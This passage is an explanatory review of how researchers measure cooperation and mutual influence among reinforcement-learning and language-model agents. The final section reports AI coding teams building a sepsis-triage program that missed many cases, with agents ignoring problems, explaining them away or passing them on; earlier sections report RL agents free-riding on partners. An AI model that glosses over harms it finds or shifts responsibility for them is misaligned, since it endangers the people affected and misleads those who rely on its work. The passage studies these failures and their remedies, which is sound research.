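Instead of shuffling time, researchers with many training runs can compare pairs of agents from the same run with pairs assembled from different runs, which have the same trends but no contact. *A test for partial correlation between repeatedly observed nonstationary nonlinear timeseries* (2021) describes this approach, which allows the records to drift as long as the runs are independent.

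Psychologists do something similar with people. *Interpersonal Physiological Synchrony During Dyadic Joint Action Is Increased by Task Novelty* compares the heartbeats of people working in pairs with those of 13,260 invented pairs, each made up of two people who did the same task but never interacted. If the invented pairs are as synchronized as the real ones, the task probably explains the synchrony.

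This comparison suits artificial agents because training another team is usually easier than recruiting another pair of people. Papadopoulos and Psannis tried a related method that compares many runs at the same round instead of pooling rounds over time. It gave one false positive in 30 tests for the social dilemma and two in 30 for the coordination race. This is promising, but 30 tests are too few to show that the method is better than shuffling within blocks.

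Comparing real pairs with invented ones, which combine agents from different runs, accounts for trends and habits that all runs share, such as always moving right when two actions are tied. A common cause within one run can still make two agents seem to influence each other, as when two predators chase the same prey.

### A shared signal can be a cause and a channel

Schreiber suggested controlling for a known common cause by including it in the prediction. The observer would test whether A's past helps predict B's next action once the prey's movements are known. But this also removes any influence A has on B through the prey.

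The social dilemma has the same difficulty. Each agent sees a count of how many others cooperated in the last round. This count is a common cause, because A and B both respond to it, and also a channel for influence, because A's action changes the count that B sees next. In games that agents actually played together, Papadopoulos and Psannis detected 593 of 600 links that ran through this count, but they acknowledge that their test could not distinguish influence from a shared response.

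The agents that ignored what they saw help to separate influence from the effect of a common cause. They did not respond to the signal, so it could not be a common cause, and any link between them and a learner had to come from their influence on the learner. The tests detected this influence far more often than they falsely reported that a learner had influenced one of these agents, which happened between 5% and 6% of the time. Agents can therefore influence learners through the signal, but this doesn't show how much of the link between two ordinary learners comes from such influence.

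Agents can also coordinate through lasting changes to their surroundings, which researchers call stigmergy. In *Stigmergic optimal transport* (2026), simulated agents lay chemical trails that others follow, and together they find efficient routes without central control. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025) describes such traces as a shared external memory. An agent may respond to a trail long after another agent laid it, and may respond to the combined trail of many agents. A test that compares two agents' latest actions could easily miss this influence.

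### Close coordination with no measured link

Two agents can coordinate directly and still have a transfer entropy of zero. Suppose each agent always copies the other's last move, and one starts with left and the other with right. Both will then alternate between left and right. Each agent's own last move perfectly predicts its next one, so its partner's past moves add nothing to the prediction.

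With three agents, testing one pair at a time can fail too. James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015), in *Information Flows?*, give an example that works as follows. A and B each choose left or right at random, and C then goes right if they chose differently and left if they chose the same. Neither A's choice nor B's alone helps predict C's action, so the transfer entropy from each to C is zero, even though the two choices together determine what C does. A predator that fills whichever gap its two teammates leave could behave much like C.

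Evidence that agents influence each other does not show that they are cooperating, since the influence may be useless or harmful. The two chimpanzees that kept out of each other's way at the stone pile seem to have influenced each other, but they never moved the stones.

### Changing what one agent does

An experimenter can get stronger evidence by changing one agent's action and watching what happens to the other. By Yuan and Shou's definition, one thing causes another if an outside change to the first can change the second. *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008) argues that causation is a separate question from whether one record helps to predict another.

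In the example of the two separate games, forcing A to defect would leave B's actions unchanged. The intervention correctly shows that A does not influence B because the experimenter chooses A's action, so neither a common cause nor a trend can link that choice to B's behavior. Chance is also less of a problem, since the experimenter can repeat the comparison from the same saved moment as often as necessary.

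Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, trained pairs of agents that could send messages. In some pairs, an agent's messages predicted its own next action, so the two seemed to be communicating, but the messages had no effect on the other agent. They proposed changing the message and measuring whether this changes how likely the receiver is to take each action.

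They also describe the opposite mistake, which is missing influence that exists. Suppose a sender always announces its next move honestly, and the receiver chooses the best reply for the payoffs in that round. If the payoffs are random, each message will precede each reply equally often, so a simple average shows no link between them. Changing the message while keeping the payoffs the same would reveal the link.

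Experimenters can also control an animal's partner. According to the review *Entropy and Fractal Techniques for Monitoring Fish Behaviour and Welfare*, researchers put a live zebrafish in a tank with a robotic replica that moved along a fixed path. The fish could not influence the replica, so any influence had to go from the replica to the fish. Transfer entropy correctly identified that direction, and the measured flow fell when the researchers added random delays to the replica's movements. Between two live fish, the flow did not differ significantly between the two directions.

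How much we can learn from an intervention depends on what it changes. *MAGIC* (2026) replaces a single action and compares what the agent's teammates would do next with and without the change. It predicts their behavior with a learned model, whose errors could hide real influence or make it appear where there is none. Replaying the actual simulation avoids that risk. *MACIE* (2025) can replace all of an agent's actions in an episode with those of a random, inactive or less capable policy, while the other agents respond normally. This is closer to partner replacement and has the same weaknesses.

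In the social dilemma, an experimenter could use three interventions to find out how A influences B:

- Change A's action and let the number of cooperators change with it.
- Change A's action but show B the original number.
- Leave A's action alone but show B a different number.

If B acts differently in the first and third cases but not in the second, A influences B through the shared signal. To find out whether this influence helps them, the experimenter could show B false numbers throughout the game and see whether the agents earn less.

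## AI partners with equal scores and different teamwork

Overcooked is a video game in which players cook and serve food together in an awkwardly arranged kitchen. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simplified version to study how well AI agents work with people. Two players move around a grid, put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. Each soup earns both players 20 points.

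Carroll and colleagues used the score "as a proxy for coordination ability", because they thought players could not score highly without coordinating well. That depends on the kitchen layout. Neither player can make and serve a soup alone in their Forced Coordination layout, but either can in Counter Circuit, by walking around a central counter. Passing onions across the counter is quicker, but only if both players do their part. One player could cook and serve every soup while the other stood still, and both would get the points.

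### One worker and one free-rider

Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, found free-riding in a version of the game that penalized effort. The team earned 1 point for picking up an onion and 10 for putting it in the pot, but each player lost 0.2 points for every move and 2 for a collision. With a standard training method, all 30 training runs ended with one player avoiding movement and collecting the reward for its partner's work.

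A simpler game from the same paper shows why. The team gets 1 point if at least one player works, and a player who works loses 0.4. A player always gets 0.6 by working, but doing nothing gets 1 if the partner works and 0 otherwise. Once one agent has learned to work, the other scores highest by doing nothing. The ordinary game has no penalty for moving, so free-riding is probably less common there, but a high score would not rule it out.

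A worker and a free-rider also behave very differently, so an observer looking only for different roles might mistake them for a team that divides its labor. Replacing their partners reveals the free-riding. When Qu and colleagues paired free-riders from different runs with each other, the pairs scored poorly.

In another experiment, each agent trained against a simulated adversary that imitated its partner but behaved somewhat worse. Both players then learned to work and earned more points than the original pairs, so the free-riders in those pairs had been lowering their teams' scores.

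### Actions that set up a partner

Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, look at the players' actions instead of their score. They describe each action by its preconditions, which must be true before a player can take it, and its effects. Two actions are interdependent if the effect of one player's action supplies a precondition for a later action by the other. For example:

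1. Player A puts an onion on the counter. The effect is that there is an onion on the counter.
2. Player B picks it up, which requires an onion on the counter.
3. B puts the onion in a pot, and it ends up in a soup that one of them serves.

Biswas and colleagues call this interdependence "constructive" because the onion contributed to a finished soup and did not just go back and forth.

Now suppose that B puts the onion back on the counter and A carries it to the pot. The onion has changed hands twice and ends up in a soup, but B's involvement achieved nothing. Neither exchange is constructive, because A gets back the onion it gave away, unchanged.

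If B instead walks past A's onion and fetches another, their actions are not interdependent. Biswas and colleagues record this as an attempt to cooperate that B did not accept.

The measure shows that one player used what the other had left, but not that either adjusted to the other. An agent that always picks up the nearest onion would take one from the counter no matter who put it there. The measure would also miss coordination that involves no object, such as stepping out of a partner's way.

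### Four AI partners

Biswas and colleagues tested four agents, COLE, MEP, HSP and FCP, which were meant to work with partners they had not trained with. Each agent's developers had first generated a varied set of artificial partners, then trained the agent to score highly with them.

When each agent played with a copy of itself in Counter Circuit, COLE and HSP both scored 120, or six soups. But the COLE pair averaged 10.23 constructive interdependencies, while the HSP pair averaged 1.82.

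The researchers then ran a study with 31 students, who each played 16 one-minute rounds. The table shows average results by layout. An "ignored attempt" is an action by the person that the AI partner could have built on but did not.

| AI partner | Layout | Score | Constructive interdependencies | Attempts ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | Counter Circuit | 76.2 | 1.89 | 70% |
| MEP | Counter Circuit | 50.0 | 0.92 | 82% |
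| HSP | Counter Circuit | 41.1 | 1.38 | 81% |
| FCP | Counter Circuit | 22.6 | 0.97 | 98% |
| COLE | Forced Coordination | 56.9 | 11.37 | 38% |
| MEP | Forced Coordination | 44.1 | 8.69 | 40% |
| HSP | Forced Coordination | 60.6 | 12.05 | 41% |
| FCP | Forced Coordination | 35.3 | 7.06 | 37% |

The correlation between score and constructive interdependence was 0.81 in Forced Coordination but only 0.19 in Counter Circuit. Biswas and colleagues conclude that the score is a reasonable guide to cooperation only in tasks that require it.

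The strong correlation comes mostly from the layout. In Forced Coordination, every soup needs three onions and a dish passed across the counter, so each soup takes four handovers. At 20 points per soup, the averages in the table come to between 3.9 and 4.0 constructive interdependencies per soup for all four AI partners. The measure therefore adds almost no information beyond the score in that kitchen.

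In Counter Circuit, measuring constructive interdependence adds information beyond the score. No AI partner averaged one constructive interdependence per soup, and FCP had the most per soup despite the lowest score.

The students had a better impression of their partners than these figures suggest. In Counter Circuit, their average agreement that their partner had responded to their attempts to work together was 3.33 out of 5, slightly above the neutral 3. Biswas and colleagues take this as a reason not to rely on questionnaires. But their count of ignored attempts may be too broad, since a player can carry only one object and might put down an onion just to free their hands for a dish. The students may also have noticed responses that the measure leaves out.

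A test with a scripted partner gives clearer evidence, because the script only put onions on the counter for the AI agent to cook and serve. COLE ignored 89% of these attempts and MEP ignored 76%. HSP and FCP ignored all of them and delivered no soup. Both could have fetched their own onions in this kitchen, so a preference for working alone can't explain a score of zero. The script may have blocked their way, or its behavior may have been too unfamiliar to them, but either way they did not adjust to it.

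Biswas and colleagues also tried rewarding agents for constructive interdependence during training. Constructive interdependence rose steadily, while the score stayed about the same. They present this as a way to get more cooperation without lowering the score, but it also means that the extra handovers produced no extra soup.

### Nearly equal returns

Cardei and colleagues found similar gaps in three other environments. In the first, agents choose among tasks scattered over a map, and if several choose the same one, the nearest keeps it and the others lose a turn. In the second, agents forage for food that they can lift only if their combined strength is sufficient. In the third, robots carry shelves through shared warehouse aisles. The researchers measured four aspects of teamwork in each:

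| Aspect | Task choice | Foraging | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interference | Agents choosing the same task | Failed lifts | Blocked moves |
| Joint completion | Tasks finished per step | Food collected per step | Deliveries per step |
| Division of labor | Number of different tasks assigned at once | How evenly agents share in successful lifts | How evenly robots share the deliveries |
| Efficiency | Turns lost to conflicts | Delay after enough agents are in place | Steps per delivery and time spent idle |

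The training method MAPPO uses information about the whole team, while IQL trains each agent separately. In the foraging game, with two agents that could see the whole map, the two methods' average returns differed by 1% (0.984 for MAPPO and 0.994 for IQL). But 53% of the MAPPO agents' lifts failed, compared with 19% for IQL, and the IQL agents collected food 16% faster (0.194 items per step against 0.167).

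The two teams' returns are so close because both teams collected nearly all of the food, and the return closely matches the share collected, however long it took.

The difference in failed lifts is less serious than it looks. Only 3.4% of the MAPPO agents' lifts failed with enough agents beside the food but too few of them lifting. Most of the other failures happened because a partner had not arrived yet. An agent that keeps trying while it waits will fail often but may lose nothing, like the pigs that lifted their log too early. The difference in speed is better evidence that the IQL teams worked more efficiently, though some of that difference may come from better routes.

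In the task-choice game, methods with nearly equal returns often differed in how many turns their agents lost to conflicts. Returns were within 1% of each other in 121 of 276 comparisons between methods. In 38 of those 121, one method's agents lost at least twice as many turns to conflicts as the other's.

### Penalizing conflicts

The agents in the task-choice game might have had so many conflicts because their reward did not penalize conflicts. To test this, Cardei and colleagues retrained teams of five agents with three methods, subtracting one point for every agent that lost a turn because another had chosen the same task. They excluded this penalty when comparing final returns.

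The rate of conflicts fell by 22.4%, 11.7% and 3.8%, depending on the method, but the return changed by less than 0.4% for all three. Cardei and colleagues conclude that an evaluation based on return alone would have missed the change in teamwork.

The result also suggests that these conflicts did little harm. Every agent loses one point per time step, so a conflict that delayed the whole team by a step would lower the return by about five points out of roughly 500, or 1%. Many conflicts probably lowered it less, because one agent can lose a turn without making the team finish later. If each wasted turn had a larger effect on the return, the same reduction in conflicts could have raised it noticeably.

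### When agents learn what a partner is good at

We might expect an agent that coordinates well to notice its partner's strengths. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, studied when agents learn to do this without being rewarded for it. They trained an agent with memory to play Overcooked, rewarding it only for the team's success. Its partners differed in how fast they could prepare ingredients and how fast they could serve soup. The agent could not see these speeds directly, but it could decide which job its partner did.

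The researchers then paired the agent with partners it had not met. To test whether the agent's memory contained information about a partner, they trained a linear probe, a simple statistical model, to predict the partner's speed from the activity in the agent's network. At the start of an episode, the probe did no better than one trained on random numbers. It became more accurate as the agent gained experience with the partner.

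The probe was much less accurate for agents that had trained with the same variety of partners but could not assign jobs to them. Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that agents learn to track a partner's abilities when they can use that information to influence the partner's behavior.

As with the simulated predators, the agents may not use the information in their networks. The probe was also more accurate for agents trained with only one partner than for those that could not assign jobs, even though training with one partner gives an agent no reason to learn to tell partners apart. Some of the information may just be a by-product of remembering what has happened in the kitchen.

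The agent's behavior is better evidence of cooperation. It tended to give partners the job they were faster at. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the partner halfway through an episode with one that had the opposite strengths. Soup production fell, then recovered as the agent moved the new partner to the other job. This is contingent responding based on the partner's abilities rather than on a single move.

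Even when it could assign jobs, the agent learned a policy that ignored what its partners could do if it was faster than they needed it to be. Mon-Williams and colleagues therefore chose a speed at which the partner's contribution mattered. They also kept only the best of five training runs for each kitchen, so the results show that agents can learn to track their partners, but not how reliably they do.

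### Two cooks and two pots

A team may be right to work separately. If a kitchen has two pots and plenty of space, two cooks who each make their own soup never have to wait for each other. Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability*, estimate how much a second cook helps when both do the whole job independently:

speed-up = 1 ÷ Σ (share of the job taken by each part ÷ speed-up of that part)

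Suppose half the job requires a pot and the other half requires nothing the cooks have to share. With two pots, a second cook doubles the speed of both halves, so the speed-up is 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ 2 + 0.5 ÷ 2) = 2. With one pot, only the second half gets faster, so the speed-up is 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ 1 + 0.5 ÷ 2) = 1.33. In that case, the cooks may do better by dividing the work, with one filling the pot and the other serving.

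Mieczkowski and colleagues trained pairs of agents in 3,200 kitchens and measured how much they specialized, from 0 (both did the same mix of actions) to 1 (they had no actions in common). Where working independently could speed up the work more, pairs specialized less (a correlation of −0.49), so agents often cooked separately. The correlation was stronger, at −0.67, in a smaller experiment where every kitchen was the same size.

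In larger and more complicated kitchens, however, agents tended to specialize even where the formula favored working independently. Mieczkowski and colleagues suggest that this is because an agent with one job has fewer routes and actions to learn. Specialization may therefore show only that the whole job was hard to learn.

The measure of specialization, like the maps of the simulated predators, doesn't include timing, so two cooks who keep switching jobs to suit each other can score the same as two who cook separately.

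### Failing to coordinate and having no need to

Two players don't need to coordinate if they do about as well separately as they would with the best joint plan. They fail to coordinate if a joint plan would do clearly better but they don't find it or can't carry it out. In both cases, an observer may see few handovers and a respectable score.

To tell whether two agents lose anything by working separately, a researcher needs to know what the best joint plan would achieve. Two cooks who deliver six soups working separately have lost nothing if the best plan also yields six, but they have missed three if it yields nine. Carroll and colleagues computed nearly optimal joint plans for two of their five kitchens, so this comparison is possible at least in small ones.

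A plan that works better when both partners cooperate may not be worth trying with an unfamiliar partner. Suppose that passing onions yields nine soups if the partner cooperates and three if it doesn't, while working separately always yields seven. Passing onions then yields more on average only if the probability that the partner will cooperate is above two-thirds. An agent that works separately may have correctly judged that the probability was lower than that.

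An experimenter could also make the agents need each other, for example by blocking an aisle of the kitchen partway through an episode. An agent that then started using the counter would have been able to coordinate all along, while one that carried on as before might never have learned how, because its training hadn't required it. The fast agents that Mon-Williams and colleagues describe would probably have trouble coordinating if they suddenly needed their partners.

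## Groups of language-model agents

The cooks in Overcooked had to learn any teamwork through training, but a developer can set up a team of language models just by writing instructions. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue the text it receives. It becomes an agent when another program lets it take actions, such as editing files, and returns the results to it.

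Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, built software teams from nine copies of one model. A team works like this:

1. Written instructions make one copy the project manager and the other eight coders.
2. The manager reads the task, divides it into eight parts and gives one to each coder.
3. Each coder works in its own conversation, so it can't see the others' reasoning.
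4. The coders save their work in a shared folder, where the others can read it and build on it.

In some versions, the agents also use a group chat or review each other's work. The agents are copies of the same program, so they behave differently only because they have read different text or because the program picks some of their words at random.

### Job titles and polite messages

Different roles are weaker evidence of cooperation among language-model agents than among lions. A coder agent writes code because it was instructed to, whereas lioness 34 took the left wing without any instruction.

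A label such as "cooperative" may not predict what an agent does. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) told agents in a repeated game that they were either cooperative or selfish. Two of the five models, Qwen3 and Grok 4.20, cooperated more when told they were selfish. Qwen3's cooperation rate was 68 percentage points higher in most versions of the game and 91 points higher in the rest.

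Messages between agents can mislead because language models easily produce thanks and agreement. A reply such as "good idea, I'll work around that" is evidence of teamwork only if the agent then does work around it. *CooperBench* (2026) gave pairs of agents separate programming tasks that could conflict. Pairs based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded only 25% of the time, around 50% less often than one agent that did both tasks. The paired agents could talk to each other, but they rarely negotiated or divided roles.

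### Copies that agree without influencing each other

If two copies of a model give the same answer, right or wrong, one may have persuaded the other, or both may have reached it separately because they have the same training. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they share a developer or underlying design.

Suppose three copies of a model each get 20% of questions wrong. If their errors were independent, all three would be wrong on 0.2³, or 0.8%, of questions. If instead all the errors fall on the hardest 40% of questions, and each copy independently gets half of those wrong, all three will be wrong on 0.4 × 0.5³, or 5%, of questions. That is about six times the first rate, although no copy has seen another's answer.

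*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) measured joint errors in the card game Hanabi, where three copies of a model each had to judge the same teammate. Differences in how hard teammates were to judge alone predicted joint errors at 3.8 to 11.2 times the rate expected if the copies erred independently.

A better baseline is how often copies agree when they answer the same questions without contact. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) made this comparison and found that agents were often more likely to succeed or fail together when they debated or passed answers along a chain. This increase is evidence that the agents influenced each other, but it doesn't show that the influence improved their answers.

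### Ten agents guess a sum

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) studies a game in which agents do badly if they all think alike. Ten agents each choose a number from 0 to 50, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't send messages or see each other's guesses, and they don't know how many others are playing. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

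Suppose the target is 137 and each of the ten agents keeps guessing the middle of the remaining range. They all guess 25, for a total of 250, and then 12, for a total of 120. Eventually they get stuck switching between 13 and 14, because ten equal guesses always add up to a multiple of ten. To reach 137, seven agents have to guess 14 while three guess 13.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions:

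- Plain: the agents received the rules and advice to guess the midpoint.
- Persona: each agent also received a character, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who likes classical music.
- Persona plus thinking about others: the instructions also told agents to consider what the others might guess.

### Redundant and synergistic information

To find out whether the agents complemented each other, Riedl measured how well two agents' current guesses predict what the pair will guess next. This information has four parts:

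total information = unique to A + unique to B + redundant + synergistic

Redundant information is available from either agent alone. Synergistic information is available only from both together.

Suppose two agents have to reach a total of 27, and each tosses a coin to choose between 13 and 14. They succeed only if they choose differently. An observer who sees only one agent's choice learns nothing about whether they succeeded, but can work it out after seeing both. The table compares this with two other cases in which the outcome is equally uncertain.

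| What decides the outcome | Information from A alone | From B alone | From both | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's choice, which B always matches | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | Redundant |
| A's choice, which B's is unrelated to | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | Unique to A |
| Whether A and B choose differently | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit | Synergistic |

Agents can show synergy without coordinating. The two agents tossing coins have a full bit of synergy, yet neither affects the other. The guessing game can also create synergy by itself. Its feedback depends on everyone's guesses, so two agents' guesses may together predict what both do next even if each is just searching for the midpoint.

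### Shuffled groups and simple searchers

Riedl therefore compared the real groups with shuffled versions of their records. One shuffle swapped guesses between agents within a round, which kept the group's total but removed any lasting difference between agents, such as one that always guessed low. Another rearranged short blocks of rounds, which broke up longer patterns of adjustment.

Guesses also settle down as a game goes on, and this shared trend can make agents appear linked when they are not. Riedl removed linear trends from the records and, in a separate check, subtracted the behavior of simulated agents that only search for the midpoint.

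Guesses from sets of three agents predicted the group's next error only when the instructions told agents to think about others. Agents given this instruction also differed from one another most consistently. Riedl concludes that combining the instruction with personas produced complementary behavior directed at the goal, while personas alone produced only stable differences between agents.

The evidence for synergy is less consistent. In the main test, significant synergy appeared in 37% of plain groups, 44% of persona groups, and only 18% of the groups told to think about others. When Riedl sorted guesses into three levels instead of two and subtracted the simple searchers' behavior, only the groups told to think about others passed. When Riedl kept the three levels but removed straight-line trends instead, only those groups failed. Riedl plausibly attributes that failure to sparse data,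 but the conclusion still depends heavily on the choice of baseline.

Besides encouraging agents to think about others, the instruction told each one to "adapt your own adjustment to complement the group", so complementary behavior would partly be the result of following the instruction. Every agent that received it also had a persona, so the experiment can't show what the instruction would do by itself.

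The three conditions did not differ significantly in how often groups found the target. Across all the groups, neither redundancy nor synergy alone predicted success, but groups with more of both did better. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) says performance improves "only when both are present". That wording is too strong for a statistical association, since Riedl did not directly set the amount of either.

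An agent in this game sees only its own guesses and the words "too high" or "too low". It would act the same way if there were no other players and a program produced the same feedback. The agents may still coordinate through the total, but none of them can adjust to a particular partner.

### An agent's own last move and its partner's

In Han and colleagues' game, agents could see what their partner did in earlier rounds. Each of five models played a copy of itself for ten rounds, without messages. In each round, both agents chose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperated, each got a penalty of 2, and if both defected, each got 6. If only one defected, it got no penalty and the other got 10. The study covered 10,000 games in five languages, with the penalties multiplied by factors from 0.01 to 1,000.

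To calculate how much the partner mattered, Han and colleagues looked at how often agents cooperated after each of the four possible results of the previous round. Let *p*(C, D) be the chance that an agent cooperates after it cooperated and its partner defected, and so on. Then:

partner effect = ½ × [*p*(C, C) − *p*(C, D)] + ½ × [*p*(D, C) − *p*(D, D)]

own-move effect = ½ × [*p*(C, C) − *p*(D, C)] + ½ × [*p*(C, D) − *p*(D, D)]

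The partner effect measures how much more often an agent cooperates when its partner cooperated in the last round than when its partner did not, with the agent's own last move held fixed. The own-move effect instead varies the agent's last move and holds its partner's fixed. Suppose an agent cooperates 90% of the time after both cooperated, 70% after only the agent did, 40% after only its partner did and 20% after neither did. The partner effect is the average of 90 − 70 and 40 − 20, or 20 percentage points. The own-move effect is the average of 90 − 40 and 70 − 20, or 50 points. An agent that always copied its partner's last move would have a partner effect of 100 points and an own-move effect of zero.

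| Model | Partner effect (points) | Own-move effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.3 | 28.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 14.1 | 27.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 16.9 | 57.3 |
| Qwen3 235B | −9.5 | 74.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 18.9 | 69.0 |

For every model, the agent's own last move mattered more than its partner's. Han and colleagues warn that this does not mean agents ignored their partners. The two effects were close for Claude, and Qwen3 cooperated slightly less after its partner had cooperated.

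The own-move effect may also be partly spurious, because the figures appear to combine agents told they were cooperative with agents told they were selfish. Suppose half the agents cooperate in 85% of rounds and half in 15%, regardless of earlier moves. An agent that has just cooperated is probably one of the first kind, so it is likely to cooperate again. This would produce an own-move effect of 49 points even though no agent responds to its own last move. Qwen3's two kinds of agent differed by about as much as in this example, or more, so its personas may explain a large part of its own-move effect of 74.9.

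An experimenter could avoid this problem by saving an agent's prompt, changing only the record of its partner's last move, and asking the agent to choose again.

### Signaling and listening

The same approach works for messages. Lowe and colleagues, whose agents sent messages that predicted their own moves but did not affect their partners, give names to the two halves of communication:

- Positive signaling means that an agent's messages are related to what it observes or does.
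- Positive listening means that messages change what the receiver does.

A coder shows positive signaling if it writes that it will build the login page and then builds it. Another coder shows positive listening if it would have built the same page but doesn't because of the message.

Lowe and colleagues showed that agents can learn to signal their actions even when no other agent can receive the signal. They retrained their agents with every message replaced by a random one before it arrived. The senders' original messages still predicted their own actions about as well as before (0.198 on the study's measure, against 0.202), because the same network layers produced both the message and the action. With separate networks, the link almost disappeared (0.028). Language models also use one network for both, so an agent's accurate announcement of its action is weak evidence that other agents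 are listening.

To test whether an agent listens to a particular message, an experimenter could do the following:

1. Save everything the receiver has read, up to and including the message.
2. Let the receiver choose its next action many times, since its choices are partly random.
3. Change one fact in the message, such as which file the sender is editing, and repeat.
4. Replace the message with unrelated text of the same length and format, and repeat.
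5. Withhold the message and repeat.

If the receiver avoids whichever file the message names, it is using the content. If any text at all has the same effect, the receiver may be responding only to the arrival of a message. Lowe and colleagues point out that a network may fail when messages disappear simply because it isn't used to blank input, which is why the fourth step matters.

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) replays the same decision while giving the agent its partner's real message, unrelated text, no message, or its own words presented as the partner's. The last version can show whether the agent's decision depends on who wrote the message. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) recommends similar comparisons for agents that exchange internal network activity instead of words. It warns that a single final score can hide opposing effects.

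### Giving one agent the whole budget

Even if agents respond to each other's messages, a team may succeed only because it uses more computation than a single agent. Removing an agent's partners also removes their computation, so a fairer test lets the remaining agent use as much computation as the whole team did.

Tran and Kiela (2026) did this in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, using questions that require several linked facts. They limited the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that a system could use for reasoning. A single agent could use the whole allowance, while a team had to divide it. The table gives average accuracy across two sets of questions and four models.

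| Reasoning tokens allowed | Single agent | Team working in sequence | Two debaters | Separate answers, judge picks one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

At every allowance except the smallest, which was too small for useful reasoning, the single agent was the best system or statistically tied with the best. Tran and Kiela argue that theory predicts this result. Messages between agents can contain only information the team has already read or worked out. An ideal single agent with all of that information could write the same messages to itself, so it should do at least as well.

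Real models make imperfect use of what they read. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the words in the material with random ones, the team working in sequence did better than the single agent. Even with clean text, the team correctly answered some questions that the single agent missed. With one model and 1,000 tokens, there were 72 such questions, compared with 124 that only the single agent answered correctly.

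Comparing the last two columns of the table helps show what communication adds. Debaters read and criticize each other's answers, while the agents in the final column never interact. Debate was more accurate with 1,000 tokens but no better with 10,000. With enough reasoning, exchanging criticism seems to have added little beyond what several independent attempts achieved, although the two systems also differed in other ways, such as how much randomness they used.

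In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) simulated about 7,950 customer-service conversations, handled either by one agent or by a team with a planner, a database operator and a policy adviser. With the same limit on generated text, the team's success rate was on average 28 percentage points lower than the single agent's. When Yang and Shi removed the limit in two cases where the single agent was weak, the team at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times as many tokens.

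However, the team was handicapped because its planner never saw the descriptions of the database tools, and its operator carried out only about a quarter of the planner's orders for changes exactly as written. Yang and Shi also discuss a broader study by Kim and colleagues, which found that teams tend to help when a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time. Yang and Shi's team did not help even in those cases, but a better-designed one might.

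An equal-budget comparison can show whether a team was worth using, but not whether its members coordinated. A team can coordinate and still lose because coordination uses tokens that a single agent would use on the task. Riedl's game can test for coordination, but it doesn't show that the task benefits from a team. A single agent choosing the whole total could find any target from 0 to 500 in at most nine guesses, so the game needs coordination only because the task is divided among ten agents.

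### When teammates make the result worse

Srinivasan and colleagues asked both their teams and their single agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but it could not do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so even if the program treated only 27 patients, the average cost would be $1,445.

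With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 but about 1 point for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On another task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. How a model performs alone, or in one kind of team task, may therefore be weak evidence of how it will behave in another team.

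Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, where each member leaves a problem for someone else. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed that it harmed patients and tried to fix it. Mythos Preview teams did all three less often than single agents, even though any member of a nine-agent team could have acted. The teams were also more likely to ignore problems, explain them away or pass them to someone else.

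When Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for these three behaviors across all five models, the single agents' average advantage fell from 24 points to 4. This result is a correlation, however. The model that read the transcripts had also been given each program's results, which could have influenced its judgments even though it had to support each one with a quotation. The behaviors also explained less of the gap on the news task.

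The agents seem to have influenced each other. The manager's division of the work changed what the coders did, and coders left teammates problems that they would probably have fixed working alone. But part of the effect may come from narrow instructions. To check, an experimenter could give a lone coder the same part of the program, with no mention of a team, and see whether it still ignored problems elsewhere.

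Whether the teams' programs were worse also depends on the standard. Missing more sepsis cases saved money, which was the other goal. Srinivasan and colleagues judge the teams against the balance between these two goals that the same model chose when it worked alone. By that standard, the agents' influence on each other did harm.

More communication did not reliably help. Reviewing each other's work did not close the sepsis gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and a group chat closed only part of it for some models. The most reliable remedy was to make one coder the safety lead, responsible for the whole program's safety and allowed to change anyone's work, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the task. The safety lead seems to have worked mainly by getting the team to test the program and fix the problems it found. The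 written requirements barely changed how often teams tested and fixed their programs, but Srinivasan and colleagues think they made the coders more cautious in their own parts.
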